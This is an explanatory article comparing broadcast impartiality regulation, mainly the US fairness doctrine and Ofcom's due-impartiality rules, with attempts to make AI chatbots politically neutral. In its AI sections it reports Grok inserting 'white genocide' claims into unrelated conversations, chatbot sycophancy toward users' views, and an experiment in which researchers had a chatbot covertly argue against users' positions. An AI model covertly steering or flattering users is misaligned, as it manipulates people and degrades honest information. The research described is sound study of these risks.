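# What broadcast impartiality regulation teaches about making AI systems politically neutral

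## What is broadcast impartiality, and why compare it with AI neutrality?

Broadcast impartiality is the duty of a radio or television station not to favour one side when it covers a contested public question. The United States imposed versions of this duty from the 1930s onward through the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), and Britain imposes one today through its communications regulator, Ofcom. AI neutrality is a newer and less settled idea. Its advocates want large language models (LLMs), the text-trained systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, to answer political questions without favouring a side.

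Few people object to either principle, but both are hard to apply. The BBC's *Guidance* (2025) on impartiality says the term is easy to define "in one sense", but it is harder to put into practice.

### Impartiality and the words around it

Suppose a station plans an hour-long programme on whether the country should adopt a carbon tax, a charge on fuels based on the carbon dioxide they release. Under *Section five* (2021) of Ofcom's broadcasting code, the station is impartial if it favours neither the tax's supporters nor its opponents. British law requires *due* impartiality, which means impartiality adequate or appropriate to the subject and the programme.

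Balance is narrower than impartiality and means giving each side the same amount of time, such as thirty minutes each. A programme can do this and still be partial, for example by setting a practised economist against a guest who has never spoken in public, and it can also be impartial with unequal shares. *Ofcom letter to the Daily Telegraph regarding due impartiality* (Walsh, 2023) denies that the British duty is a "mathematical construct" of equal airtime. Two-sided balance also leaves out anyone who stands on neither side, such as a person who wants to cut emissions by regulation rather than by tax. *It isn't a beauty contest* (Petley) describes a 2007 report for the BBC by John Bridcut, which argued for including a wide spectrum of opinion rather than simply setting left against right.

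Strict neutrality means having no position at all. A strictly neutral station would take no view on a tax, or on whether an elected parliament should decide on it. British broadcasters do not promise this. The BBC states that its standards do not require "absolute neutrality on every issue" or detachment from democratic principles. Writers on AI use "neutrality" more loosely, mostly to mean what a broadcaster would call impartiality.

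Objectivity concerns method. An objective reporter reaches conclusions from evidence that other people can check, and might conclude that a carbon tax abroad cut emissions, even though that finding helps one side. Accuracy is simpler, and Ofcom's *Guidance Notes Section Five* (2025) describe it as "getting the facts right". If a guest claims that a carbon tax would double the price of petrol, when the bill before parliament would raise it by 5%, an accurate broadcaster corrects the claim, whichever side the correction hurts. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) also uses the carbon tax to distinguish questions of value from questions of fact. Whether to favour the tax depends on values, but whether the climate is changing is a question of fact. A station that presented the second question as evenly contested would commit false balance, which means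 presenting two positions as comparably supported when the evidence strongly favours one.

Pluralism is the variety of views that an audience can find. A station that runs a film in favour of the tax on Monday and one against it on Tuesday offers internal pluralism, which is variety within a single outlet. A country with one newspaper for the tax and another against it has external pluralism, even if neither paper is impartial.

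### Broadcast licences and three sets of rules

A broadcast licence is a government's permission to transmit, often on an assigned frequency. It comes with conditions, and a regulator can punish broadcasters that breach them. American and British newspapers need no such permission. Two radio stations on the same frequency in the same area interfere with each other, so governments had to choose who could broadcast. Officials reasoned that the few they chose owed something to everyone else. Under this scarcity rationale, limited spectrum justifies duties on broadcasters that would be unlawful for newspapers. The US Supreme Court accepted this reasoning in the 1969 *Red Lion* case.

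Fear of propaganda was a second reason for impartiality rules. Revolutions in Communication's *Fairness Doctrine & the Equal Time Rule* traces the American rules partly to the belief, common in the 1930s, that propaganda works best on people who hear nothing else. This argument does not depend on a shortage of frequencies. Ofcom now licenses around 2,000 television and radio services, and Walsh defends the British duty without appealing to scarcity, arguing that audiences should hear a range of voices. The distinction matters for AI because running a chatbot does not require a scarce frequency.

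The fairness doctrine, an FCC policy from 1949 to 1987, required licensed broadcasters to cover controversial public issues and to air contrasting views on them. A station could therefore violate the policy by avoiding all such issues or by presenting only one side.

The equal-time rule, formally "equal opportunities", is a separate American statute that is still in force, Section 315 of the Communications Act of 1934. Whatever the issue, a station that gives airtime to one candidate must offer comparable time to rivals for the same office, with exemptions for genuine news coverage. The rule would apply to the carbon-tax hour only if a candidate appeared in it.

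Britain's due impartiality requirement is older than Ofcom, but the current rule comes from section 320 of the Communications Act 2003, in force since December of that year. Television and national radio services must preserve due impartiality on matters of political or industrial controversy and current public policy, and the company that provides a service may not air its own opinions on them.

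### How a chatbot arrives at a political answer

When someone asks a chatbot "Should we have a carbon tax?", the answer depends on choices that several people made at different times, sometimes without politics in mind. No editor decides how the chatbot should answer each question.

The developer first trains a model to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing. The model learns arguments about carbon taxes in roughly the proportions and tone of that writing. If the collection contains more well-written defences of the tax than well-written attacks, the model will probably produce a better defence than attack. The collection also has an end date, so the model does not automatically know about a candidate who entered the race last week, as Anthropic explains of its model Claude.

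Human feedback comes next. People, or other models standing in for them, compare possible answers, and further training makes the preferred kind more likely. The model's answers come to reflect the raters' tastes and whatever the developer has told them to look for. Anthropic, for example, rewards Claude for answers that reflect a chosen set of values, and trains it to treat opposing political viewpoints with equal depth and rigour. Claude is therefore shaped by one company's idea of fairness before the public uses it.

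The company that runs the product then adds instructions, usually in a system prompt, which is text that comes before every conversation and that users don't normally see. Editing it takes minutes and can change the answers that millions of people receive. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, describe how, in May 2025, the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. The episode added to fears that companies could use system prompts or training to steer what users believe.

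The user's wording can also change the reply, so "What are the arguments about a carbon tax?" and "Why do they want to tax my drive to work?" may get different answers. Stray and colleagues took questions from Reddit that ranged from neutral to angry, and found that people approved significantly less of the answers to the charged ones. Users also disclose their political views. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes Adam Johnson, a West Virginia voter who told ChatGPT about his party voting habits and his left-leaning view of immigration while using it to compare Senate candidates. He described the chatbot as "kind of a people pleaser", a tendency researchers call sycophancy.

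Finally, the product may search the web and give the model passages to work from, so the answer depends on which passages the product selects. This step often goes wrong. The European Broadcasting Union and the BBC found sourcing problems in 31 per cent of the AI assistants' answers they tested in 2025, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026).

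A model's default response is the one it gives when neither the user nor the operator has asked for a particular stance. Stray and colleagues found that the defaults of GPT, Gemini, Claude and Llama leaned liberal on average, and that Grok's did not. The lean could have come from the training text, the raters or the instructions without anyone at those companies choosing it. Outsiders have little way to tell which because, as the researcher Rafael Batista told NPR, companies do not disclose how they train commercial models or how those models select sources.

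### From a word to a test

Operationalizing neutrality means turning it into a rule that people can follow and be tested against. On major controversies, for example, Ofcom's code requires "an appropriately wide range of significant views", each given due weight, in every programme or in clearly linked ones. A producer can use that rule when booking guests for a programme on a carbon tax, and Ofcom can later watch the recording and find a breach. Deciding what counts as "appropriately", "significant" and "due" still takes a good deal of judgement, but the producer at least knows what any dispute will be about.

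For chatbots, Stray and colleagues propose a definition of neutrality called maximum equal approval. To apply it to a carbon tax, a tester shows the same answers to supporters and opponents of the tax, asks each group how much it approves of them, and looks for the answer that both groups approve of as highly and as equally as possible. In a paired-prompt test, which needs no survey, the tester asks the model for one essay in favour of the tax and one against it, then compares their effort and quality. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes an automated evaluation with a similar aim.

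Ofcom's test and the approval survey can give different results, because Ofcom judges what a programme contained and the survey measures how people reacted to an answer. An accurate answer may score badly with a group that dislikes the facts. Stray and colleagues deal with this by keeping to questions of values, but they leave it to others to decide which questions those are.

### Why the comparison comes up now

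More people are getting news from chatbots. Across the countries covered by the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), weekly use for news rose from 7 to 10 per cent in a year, and reached 17 per cent in the youngest age group. Only 1 per cent of people called AI their main source. A third of those who use chatbots for news ask them whether a news source is reliable, so chatbots also have some influence over how people regard broadcasters. Growth came mainly from Asia, Africa, Latin America and southern and eastern Europe. Press Gazette reported none in Britain or the United States, the two countries whose broadcasting rules are the obvious precedents.

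*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults, found that about half use chatbots and 13 per cent use them for news. The second figure probably understates how many people encounter politics through chatbots, since someone who asks how a carbon tax would affect their heating bill may not think of that as news. Governments have also taken an interest. A US order of July 2025 restricts federal purchases of AI that officials regard as ideological (Fortune, 2025).

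The other reason is evidence that conversations with models change political attitudes. *DeliberationBench* (2026) found shifts across 4,088 conversations on a range of topics, similar to those in deliberative polls, where a sample of citizens discusses an issue at length. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) summarises an experiment by Fisher and colleagues in which politically biased models moved people's policy opinions and budget choices towards the models' side, even when that side opposed their own party.

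Those results come from people whom researchers had asked to talk about politics, whereas Velez and colleagues tested ordinary use. They gave 3,160 people a general-purpose chatbot and, for eight weeks in 2026, had it argue covertly against some users' views on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the conversation offered an opening. Another group used an unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation on the same subject. The single conversation moved attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no version of the policy question. Eight weeks of covert argument moved them by 0.034 standard deviations, or about one point, and the one-point figure was too small to distinguish from zero. The topic never came up for four in ten people in the covert group, but even those with whom the chatbot did argue its assigned side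 moved by only an estimated 0.068 standard deviations. One possible reason is that the covert arguments were short. The sentences that named basic income came to a median of 54 words per covert conversation, compared with 212 in the open one.

So the fear that a company could swing an electorate by slipping opinions into recipes and travel plans looks exaggerated, at least when the company pushes a single issue and changes only the model's instructions. The experiment is less reassuring about people who bring up politics themselves, as Johnson did, because those conversations give a model the most opportunity to persuade. Such people are a small share of users. Velez and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis from late September 2026 in which elections and voting accounted for about 0.51 per cent of US conversations with Claude, and politics, policy and social issues overall for about 5.75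 per cent. The researchers also expect these users to be politically engaged already and hard to persuade.

### One programme, many private answers

The main reason to doubt the comparison is that a broadcast is one public programme, while a chatbot gives many private answers. Everyone who tunes in to the carbon-tax hour hears the same programme. An opponent of the tax who feels cheated can complain, and the regulator can play the recording. A chatbot gives each user a different text, partly shaped by that user's questions, and nobody else may ever read it. In the experiment by Velez and colleagues, the covert group alone held 92,308 sessions. No regulator could review a popular chatbot's output the way Ofcom reviews a programme.

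The privacy of chatbot conversations also means that output can be balanced overall without giving each user a balanced view. Section 320 lets a broadcaster achieve due impartiality over a series of programmes, so Tuesday's film can answer Monday's. Someone who asks a chatbot about the carbon tax once gets no second answer to balance the first. A sycophantic model could agree with every supporter and every opponent of the tax, so that its output as a whole looked balanced while each person heard only their own side. As Batista described the result to NPR, users leave more confident "without necessarily learning more about the world".

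In one respect, a chatbot is easier to examine than a live presenter, because a tester can ask it the same question a thousand times before the public sees it. Velez and colleagues suggest independent audits of this kind, which could detect when a model's answers to fixed questions become more political. But such an audit captures the answers a stranger gets, whereas Johnson talked with ChatGPT for hours and already used it for meal planning and job hunting.

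## How did the US fairness doctrine work in practice?

From 1941 the FCC barred American radio stations from broadcasting editorials, meaning opinions presented as the station's own. Some broadcasters disputed the ban and others were unsure what it allowed, so the commission held hearings in 1948 with 49 witnesses. Its June 1949 report, *Editorializing by Broadcast Licensees*, lifted the ban and set out the policy that became known as the fairness doctrine.

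### Two duties and a lot of discretion

The report set a standard of reasonableness for both of the doctrine's duties. Stations had to give a reasonable share of airtime to public issues that mattered in their community, and give the public a reasonable opportunity to hear opposing positions on those issues.

The hearings had produced two simpler proposals. The stricter one would have required a station to arrange for all sides to appear before giving time to any of them. The FCC objected that opponents could then stop a programme by refusing to take part. The looser one would only have required a station not to shut anyone out. The FCC rejected that too, because it wanted stations to play "a conscious and positive role" in presenting opposing views, whether or not anybody had asked for time.

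Stations largely decided for themselves how to comply with the doctrine. They chose the subjects, format, range of opinion and speakers. They did not have to present both sides in the same programme or, as the FCC confirmed in 1974, give them equal time. The FCC judged whether a station had made an honest and reasonable effort across its programming as a whole, and it promised not to punish honest mistakes.

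This freedom had limits. A station could not justify a one-sided campaign by pointing to balance in the rest of its schedule. Nor could it "stack the cards" by picking spokesmen to favour one side, or distort the basic facts of a controversy. The duty extended only to "responsible" viewpoints, and the FCC did not define that word.

Some witnesses feared that the FCC would end up ruling on the merits of political disputes. The commission replied that if a station let only supporters of a bill before Congress speak, officials could see the violation without having any opinion of the bill. That is true, but it is much easier to spot a missing side than to judge whether a side that did appear got enough coverage. Commissioner E. M. Webster, who voted for the report, complained that it still did not tell broadcasters plainly what they could and could not do.

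### What happened to a complaint

The FCC relied on complaints to enforce the fairness doctrine and did not monitor stations itself. Rowan (1984) followed one complaint from start to finish in *Broadcast Fairness*. In September 1979, CBS broadcast a ten-minute report on motorcycle safety that strongly favoured helmets. Ed Armstrong, an officer of the motorcyclists' organisation Abate, thought the report was unfair to people who opposed compulsory helmet laws.

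Complaints had to go to the broadcaster first. Armstrong wrote to CBS within days, and CBS replied that the report was accurate and objective. In January 1980 Abate took the complaint to the FCC.

There the complainant carried the burden of proof. Judges on the federal appeals court in Washington listed the requirements in the D.C. Circuit's *American Security Council Education Foundation v. Federal Communications Commission* (1979). The complainant had to give:

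- the station;
- the particular controversial issue it had discussed;
- the date and time of the programme;
- the grounds for claiming that the station had presented only one side;
- whether the station had offered, or planned to offer, time for other views.

Because the FCC judged a station's overall programming, complainants also had to state that they regularly followed its news and public affairs output. Someone angered by a single programme could not easily meet these requirements. The requirements also suited complaints about one-sided coverage far better than complaints that a station had ignored an issue, where there was no broadcast to identify.

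Most letters went no further than a clerk or analyst. By Rowan's account, staff filed about half as needing no response. They answered about half of the rest with a five-page form explaining how much more a complaint required, and most people who received it never wrote again. Milton Gross, the official in charge, told Rowan, "Of course we make it tough." The FCC said it did this because stations might avoid controversy altogether if they had to defend themselves against every vague accusation.

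If a complaint was strong enough, the FCC asked the station to respond. In Armstrong's case it did so in September 1980, almost a year after the broadcast. CBS's lawyers argued that helmet wearing was not a controversial issue of public importance and that, in any case, both sides had appeared. The FCC then applied its test of whether the broadcaster had acted reasonably and in good faith, even if the FCC would have made different choices.

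In its April 1981 decision, the FCC noted that the programme had given 30 seconds to a supporter of helmets and 15 seconds to an opponent, and said it could not find that CBS had acted unreasonably. These timings left out most of what made the report persuasive, such as the scene in which a badly injured rider struggled to speak. But weighing that scene would have meant second-guessing CBS's editors, which the FCC was trying to avoid. When the FCC did overrule a network's editorial judgement, over a documentary about pensions, a D.C. Circuit panel reversed it in *National Broadcasting Company, Inc. v. Federal Communications Commission*.

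A station that lost a fairness complaint usually received a letter of admonition or a request to explain how it would comply. The normal remedy was to broadcast more of the opposing views. In 1980, the San Francisco station KKHI aired 135 advertisements for a ballot measure to repeal rent control and apparently nothing against it. The FCC demanded an explanation within four days and rejected the first one it got. Nineteen days after the FCC's first inquiry, the station reported that it had given the measure's opponents 42 free advertisements. The doctrine worked well here because the issue was narrow, one side was almost entirely absent, and a few more broadcasts could correct the imbalance before the vote.

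A complaint about general political slant fared much worse. The American Security Council Education Foundation transcribed a year of CBS evening news reports it considered relevant to national security, and sorted every sentence into one of three positions. About 62 per cent of the sentences fitted the view that the threat to the United States was smaller than the government thought, or that the country should do less about it. Under 4 per cent fitted the opposite view. The FCC dismissed the complaint and the D.C. Circuit agreed, because "national security" was not a particular, well-defined issue. The foundation had pooled arms control, the Vietnam war, relations with China and amnesty for draft evaders, and an opinion on one of these does not answer an opinion on another. The court held only that the foundation's numbers could not settle whether CBS was balanced. The objection to pooling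 separate issues also applies to any single score for a chatbot's political lean that averages its answers on unrelated subjects.

### How often complainants won

They hardly ever did.

| Fiscal year | Complaints counted | Stations asked to respond | Rulings against stations | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1973 | about 2,400 | 94 | not stated | D.C. Circuit |
| 1973–76 | 49,801 | about 4 per 1,000 | about 1 per 1,000 | Rowan |
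| 1980 | 10,301 | 28 | 6 | Rowan |
| 1981 | 5,932 | not stated | 3 | Rowan |

The four-year total, which Rowan takes from research by Steven Simmons, averages more than 12,000 complaints a year, so it must have been compiled differently from the 1973 figure of 2,400. Telephone calls may explain the gap. Rowan found that 80 to 90 per cent of the "complaints" in FCC statistics were calls, which the commission did not pursue unless the caller followed up with documents. In an election year such as 1980, the commission received perhaps 1,000 to 2,000 letters. Six adverse rulings from that many letters is a success rate of roughly 0.3 to 0.6 per cent, which is several times the headline rate but still tiny. The three rulings in 1981 all concerned stations that had failed to identify a sponsor properly, and none rested on unbalanced programming alone.

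The procedure screened out most complaints before anyone examined the programming, so the figures don't show that stations were nearly always fair. They also don't show that the doctrine had little effect, because some stations must have satisfied complainants privately, and the FCC's count of rulings would miss those cases. Broadcasters also worried about more than the likely penalty. A lawyer for their trade association told Rowan that a station believed its licence was at risk whenever a fairness issue arose.

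### Rules that gave particular people airtime

The general doctrine gave nobody a right to speak on air, because the station could choose who presented the other side or present it itself. In 1967, the FCC wrote two narrower rules into its regulations that took away that choice.

The personal attack rule applied when someone attacked the honesty, character or integrity of an identified person or group during discussion of a controversial public issue. Within a week, the station had to notify the target, send a script, tape or summary of the attack, and offer a reasonable opportunity to reply on air. The rule exempted newscasts, news interviews and live coverage of news events, as well as attacks on foreign public figures and candidates' attacks on one another.

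When a station endorsed or opposed a candidate, the political editorial rule gave it 24 hours to notify the candidates it had not endorsed, or the one it had opposed, and to offer time for a reply by the candidate or a spokesman. If the editorial aired in the last 72 hours before an election, the station had to make the offer early enough for the reply to be useful. According to Magarian's *Substantive Media Regulation in Three Dimensions*, both rules outlasted the general doctrine and remained in force until 2000.

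A third addition was the Cullman principle, which came from a 1963 case involving the Cullman Broadcasting Company. The FCC held that if a station had aired one side of an issue and could not find a sponsor for the other, it had to air the other side for free. Otherwise, a well-funded campaign could have bought all the discussion of an issue on a station. This is why KKHI had to run advertisements for free.

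### Red Lion and Tornillo

The case that tested these rules began in November 1964 with a 15-minute programme on WGCB, a small radio station in Pennsylvania. The Reverend Billy James Hargis discussed a critical book about Barry Goldwater, that year's Republican presidential candidate, and then attacked its author, the journalist Fred Cook. Hargis said that a newspaper had fired Cook for making false charges and that Cook had worked for a publication with Communist links. The attack lasted two minutes, according to a chapter title in Friendly's *The Good Guys, the Bad Guys and the First Amendment* (1975).

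Cook asked for free time to reply and the station refused. The FCC ordered it to provide the time, whether or not Cook could pay. As a lawyer told the U.S. Supreme Court at oral argument, the commission had treated the truth of Hargis's accusations as irrelevant to Cook's right to reply.

In 1969 the U.S. Supreme Court upheld both the order and the 1967 rules. It found that Congress had accepted the fairness doctrine in a 1959 amendment to the Communications Act. Its constitutional argument, known as the scarcity rationale, was that there are fewer frequencies than people who want to broadcast. If 100 people want to broadcast and there are ten frequencies, the government has to turn 90 away. Nobody has a constitutional right to be one of the ten, so the government may require those it chooses to share their frequencies with others. The government could have divided each frequency among several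 speakers by time of day, and an occasional right of reply was milder than that. The Court treated the audience's free-speech interest as the most important one.

The broadcasters raised two objections that became more important later. They said that having to broadcast replies would lead stations to avoid controversy, which lawyers call a chilling effect. The Court called this speculative, but said it would reconsider if experience showed that the rules reduced the amount or quality of coverage. The broadcasters also said that new technology was ending the shortage of frequencies. The Court replied that demand for frequencies had grown too, and that established stations owed much of their advantage to the government having chosen them initially. It also made clear that it was not approving everything the FCC might do, and that a ban on a particular programme, for example, would have raised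 harder questions.

Five years later the Court reached the opposite result for newspapers. A Florida law required any paper that attacked a political candidate to print the candidate's reply. Pat Tornillo, a candidate for the state legislature, invoked it against the *Miami Herald*, and in *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974) the Court struck the law down. It reasoned that a compulsory reply takes up space and money, and that deciding what goes into a newspaper is the editor's job. Both points also apply to radio stations. Magarian describes the decision as a sharp contrast to *Red Lion*. The two are compatible mainly because of the scarcity rationale, so anyone who doubts it will find it hard to explain why Cook could demand a reply and Tornillo could not.

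### Cigarettes and the problem of where to stop

In June 1967, the FCC extended the doctrine to cigarette commercials in a letter to the New York station WCBS-TV (reprinted in Kahn's *Documents of American Broadcasting*). The commercials made no explicit argument, but they associated smoking with vitality and good health, and the FCC concluded that stations carrying them also had to broadcast the case against smoking. The D.C. Circuit upheld the policy in *Banzhaf v. FCC* (1968). Congress later banned cigarette advertising from radio and television.

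But many other products raise public issues in the same indirect way. The White House telecommunications office traced the resulting disputes in a chronology called *Fairness Doctrine*. Environmental campaigners argued that advertisements for large cars and high-octane petrol promoted air pollution, much as cigarette advertisements promoted disease. The FCC insisted that cigarettes were unique, but in 1971 the D.C. Circuit disagreed. That year the FCC found that advertisements for the oil company Esso had touched on the controversy over the Alaska pipeline without mentioning it, but decided that NBC had covered the opposing view well enough elsewhere.

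In 1974 the commission abandoned this reasoning and stopped applying the doctrine to advertisements unless they discussed a public issue in an "obvious and meaningful way". This gave broadcasters a clearer rule, but advertisements that implied a position without stating it no longer required a response.

### Two stations that lost their licences

The FCC could take away a licence for breaches of the fairness doctrine, but it never did so on that ground alone. It came closest with WXUR, a station in Media, Pennsylvania. A religious group led by the conservative preacher Carl McIntire had obtained the station after promising to follow the doctrine. One of its hosts agreed on air with a caller who blamed Jews for obscene mail. The FCC refused to renew the licence because the station had consistently failed to present opposing views, broken the personal attack rule, and misrepresented its plans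 to the commission. In *Brandywine-Main Line Radio v. FCC* (1972), a divided D.C. Circuit upheld the refusal, but only the misrepresentation finding had majority support, so the case is weak evidence that a broadcaster could lose its licence for unfairness alone.

The strongest evidence the doctrine's defenders have is the case of WLBT, a television station in Jackson, Mississippi. Its general manager belonged to the city's white Citizens Council, a segregationist group. The station refused to carry local programmes about integration and sometimes cut off network news coverage of civil rights. When James Meredith tried to enrol as the first black student at the University of Mississippi, the manager went on air to urge white viewers to rally at the campus and keep him out. Friendly, whom Rowan quotes, found no record that the station had ever invited a black person to discuss a controversial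 issue during the civil rights struggle.

This was very close to the FCC's own example of the bill in Congress. Officials did not need a theory of balance, or an opinion on integration, to see that WLBT had kept one side off the air. Viewers in Jackson also had no obvious way to correct the problem themselves, since they could not simply start a rival station. If broadcasters had no duty to present opposing views, a regulator would have no grounds to object to this part of WLBT's conduct.

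But WLBT lost its licence under the Communications Act, which allows renewal only when it serves the public interest, and not under the fairness doctrine. A successful fairness complaint would normally have led to extra programmes. Regulators had used the public-interest test long before 1949. *Social Media Regulation in the Public Interest* (Samples and Matzko, 2020) describes how, in the early 1930s, the FCC's predecessor closed down the Los Angeles station of the Reverend Bob Shuler, who had used it to attack local officials. The United Church of Christ and others objected to WLBT's renewal under this broader test in 1964. Their challenge also covered discrimination against black people in the station's entertainment programmes, which lay outside a rule about controversial issues.

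The FCC handled the case badly. It renewed the station's licence for one year, even though it had the doctrine to enforce and a well-documented complaint against an extreme offender. In March 1966 the D.C. Circuit held that representatives of the audience had a right to take part in the renewal proceedings, and sent the case back. The FCC still let the station keep its licence. When the case returned to the court, the judges criticised the commission's "profound hostility" to the viewers who had intervened, and ordered it to cancel the renewal.

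The WLBT case is much stronger evidence for a duty to present opposing views than for the FCC's way of enforcing one. It also tells us little about ordinary stations, which rarely excluded a whole side so openly. Its most lasting effect was probably on who could get a hearing at the FCC. *Reluctant Regulators* (Cole and Oettinger, 1978) describes commissioners who were used to dealing with broadcasters and their lawyers, and who now found community groups and minority representatives in the hearing room, where the courts had confirmed their right to be.

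## Why was the fairness doctrine repealed, and what changed afterwards?

The case that ended the fairness doctrine began in the summer of 1982, when the television station WTVH in Syracuse, New York, ran advertisements calling the Nine Mile II nuclear power plant a "sound investment for New York". A local group, the Syracuse Peace Council, complained that viewers had not heard the arguments against the plant. The FCC agreed in December 1984 and gave the station's owner, the Meredith Corporation, 20 days to say how it would correct the imbalance. Meredith asked the FCC to reconsider, arguing that the doctrine was unconstitutional.

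### How the doctrine ended

In August 1985, the FCC's *Fairness Report* concluded that the doctrine harmed the public interest, mainly by discouraging stations from covering controversial issues. It also objected to officials judging the content of programmes, and warned that politicians in power could abuse the doctrine. Finally, it argued that audiences no longer needed the protection, since 96 per cent of households with a television could receive at least five stations over the air in 1984, up from 83 per cent in 1972.

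The FCC kept the doctrine anyway because it was unsure whether Congress had made it a legal requirement in 1959, and it wanted to give Congress time to consider the report. Meredith therefore remained in breach of a rule that the FCC thought harmful.

Two decisions of the D.C. Circuit made this position hard to sustain. The first, *Telecommunications Research and Action Center v. FCC* (TRAC, 1986), concerned teletext, a service that sent pages of text along with the television signal. The court held that the 1959 amendment had not written the doctrine into statute, so the FCC was free to drop it. The legal commentary *After TRAC* called this a "bombshell" because no court had held it before. Then, in *Meredith Corp. v. FCC* (1987), the court held that the FCC could not ignore Meredith's constitutional objection to a policy the FCC itself had made. It had to either rule on the objection or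 find that enforcing the doctrine was against the public interest.

In June 1987 Congress passed a bill that would have made the doctrine a statute, but President Reagan vetoed it on free-speech grounds. The FCC abolished the doctrine on 4 August. The trade magazine Broadcasting (1987) reported that the commission's chairman, Dennis Patrick, then tried to visit three leading members of Congress to repair relations, and that none would meet him.

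The FCC had declared the doctrine unconstitutional and bad policy. In *Syracuse Peace Council v. Federal Communications Commission* (1989), the D.C. Circuit upheld the repeal on policy grounds alone, which left *Red Lion* in force.

The rules on personal attacks and political editorials lasted another 13 years, mostly through inertia. FCC commissioners deadlocked over them in June 1998, and *Joint Statement of Commissioners Powell and Furchtgott-Roth* (1998) complained that the rules had lost their legal basis more than a decade earlier. In 2000 the FCC suspended the rules and asked for more time to study them, but the D.C. Circuit ordered it to repeal them. Judge Judith Rogers wrote that it was "difficult to imagine" what would be unreasonable delay if this was not, in a passage quoted by the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press. The fairness doctrine itself stayed in the FCC's rulebook,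 without effect, until the commission deleted it in August 2011.

### The chilling-effect argument

In its 1985 report, the FCC tried to supply the evidence of a chilling effect that the Supreme Court had found lacking in *Red Lion*. Its argument started from a difference between the doctrine's two duties. A station that aired one side of any controversial public issue had to provide the other side, but it was almost always safe if it ignored the issue. This was because the duty to cover issues applied only to those of critical importance to the community, and the FCC presumed that stations were complying. By 1985 it had found only one station in breach for failing to cover a particular issue.

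Discussing an issue could also be expensive, even for a station that had done nothing wrong. In September 1971 the FCC received a complaint that KREM-TV in Spokane, Washington, had given unbalanced coverage to a bond issue for an international exposition. The FCC cleared the station twenty months later. By then KREM had spent at least $20,000 on legal costs, about 12 per cent of the average Spokane television station's profit in 1972, and its managers and news staff had spent 481 hours on the case. NBC's successful defence of its pensions documentary took four years and cost about $100,000. Stations that lost had to give up airtime they could have sold, and every station had to renew its licence periodically.

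The FCC concluded that a cautious station would cover just enough controversy to satisfy the first duty and avoid the rest. It cited its own treatment of WXUR, which lost its licence in the McIntire case. The official who first heard that case had found it "almost inconceivable" that any station could have aired a greater variety of opinions. Stations that aired hardly any controversy were seldom challenged.

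Defenders of the doctrine replied that so few complaints reached stations that broadcasters' fear of them was irrational. The FCC answered that managers respond to the risk as they see it. This seems right, since a manager deciding whether to run a programme can't know in advance which complaints the FCC will dismiss.

### How good was the evidence?

The best evidence concerned paid advertising, and some of it came from the doctrine's supporters. The Public Media Center, which helped campaigners use the doctrine to obtain airtime, described a dispute in California over a proposed deposit on drinks containers. When the drinks industry began advertising against the proposal, supporters of the deposit wrote to all 500 stations in the state. They asked for free time to reply and pointed out that stations could avoid having to provide it by refusing the industry's advertisements. Fewer than a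 third of the stations sold the industry any airtime. The National Rifle Association, which also supported the doctrine, said that stations had turned down its advertisements on ballot measures because they did not want to give opponents free time to reply.

These cases show that the doctrine kept some speech off the air, but they depend heavily on the Cullman principle, which made stations pay for the reply. They provide less evidence about journalism, for which the FCC relied mainly on broadcasters' own accounts. The CBS anchorman Dan Rather recalled that colleagues at a radio station had worried about the FCC, while those at the newspaper that owned it had not. A radio station in southern California cancelled a series on religious cults because its manager feared the cost of defending against a complaint.

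When the FCC repealed the doctrine in 1987, it said it had "over 60 reported instances" of inhibited coverage. The National Association of Broadcasters, a trade association that wanted the doctrine abolished, had supplied 45 broadcasters' accounts. Black Citizens for a Fair Media reviewed the association's examples and rejected 33. It said nine merely expressed hostility to the doctrine, 11 described complaints that had not led anyone to drop a programme, and in six the public had ended up with more information. The D.C. Circuit noted that the FCC never answered this breakdown directly.

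The commission defended the use of broadcasters' testimony. It argued that only broadcasters could know why they had dropped a programme, and that admitting to timidity could damage their reputations or get them into trouble with the commission. The first point is fair. The second is weak because the commission was openly considering abolishing the rule, so a broadcaster who claimed to have suffered under it had more to gain than to lose.

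A larger problem is that the FCC claimed the doctrine reduced coverage of controversial issues overall. To know this, it would have had to weigh every programme that stations dropped against every reply they aired only because of the doctrine, such as the 42 free advertisements on KKHI. The D.C. Circuit wrote that it was "frankly uncertain how anyone could be sure either way". The doctrine had applied since 1949, so there were no unregulated stations for comparison. The judges still upheld the repeal because courts give agencies a lot of leeway in making predictions, and because the FCC could reasonably object to officials supervising programmes.

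### What happened to radio

Repeal allowed a before-and-after comparison. If fear of the doctrine had kept stations away from controversy, news and talk should have increased once it was gone. *Was the Fairness Doctrine a "Chilling Effect"?* (Hazlett and Sosa, 1997) found a clear break in the trend around 1987, when informational formats began to grow relative to others.

*"Chilling" the Internet?*, a companion article by the economists Hazlett and Sosa (1998), gives the figures. They come from an industry yearbook that listed the formats of American radio stations from 1975 to 1995, counting any format that a station broadcast for more than 20 hours a week. Informational programming, which combined news, talk and public affairs, grew from 4.29 per cent of AM formats in 1975 to 27.60 per cent in 1995. Of that 23.31-point rise, 20.89 points came after the doctrine's repeal in 1987, and only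 about 2.4 points came in the 12 years before it.

In 1981 the FCC dropped guidelines that had called for at least 8 per cent non-entertainment programming on AM stations and 6 per cent on FM. The same researchers found that this earlier deregulation had little effect on the supply of informational programming, which suggests that lighter regulation in general was not enough to produce the later boom.

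But the doctrine had applied to FM as well, and there the informational share rose only from 4.64 to 7.39 per cent over the 20 years. If the doctrine had been the only thing holding talk back, FM should have changed more. The difference is probably due to music, which sounds better on FM. FM overtook AM in total listening in 1979, and AM stations needed something else to broadcast. Music fell from 90.8 per cent of AM formats in 1975 to 51.7 per cent in 1995. Hazlett and Sosa conclude that repeal allowed AM stations to exploit their advantage in talk. Competition from FM explains why talk grew on AM, but that competition had been building for years before 1987, so it does not explain the sudden break.

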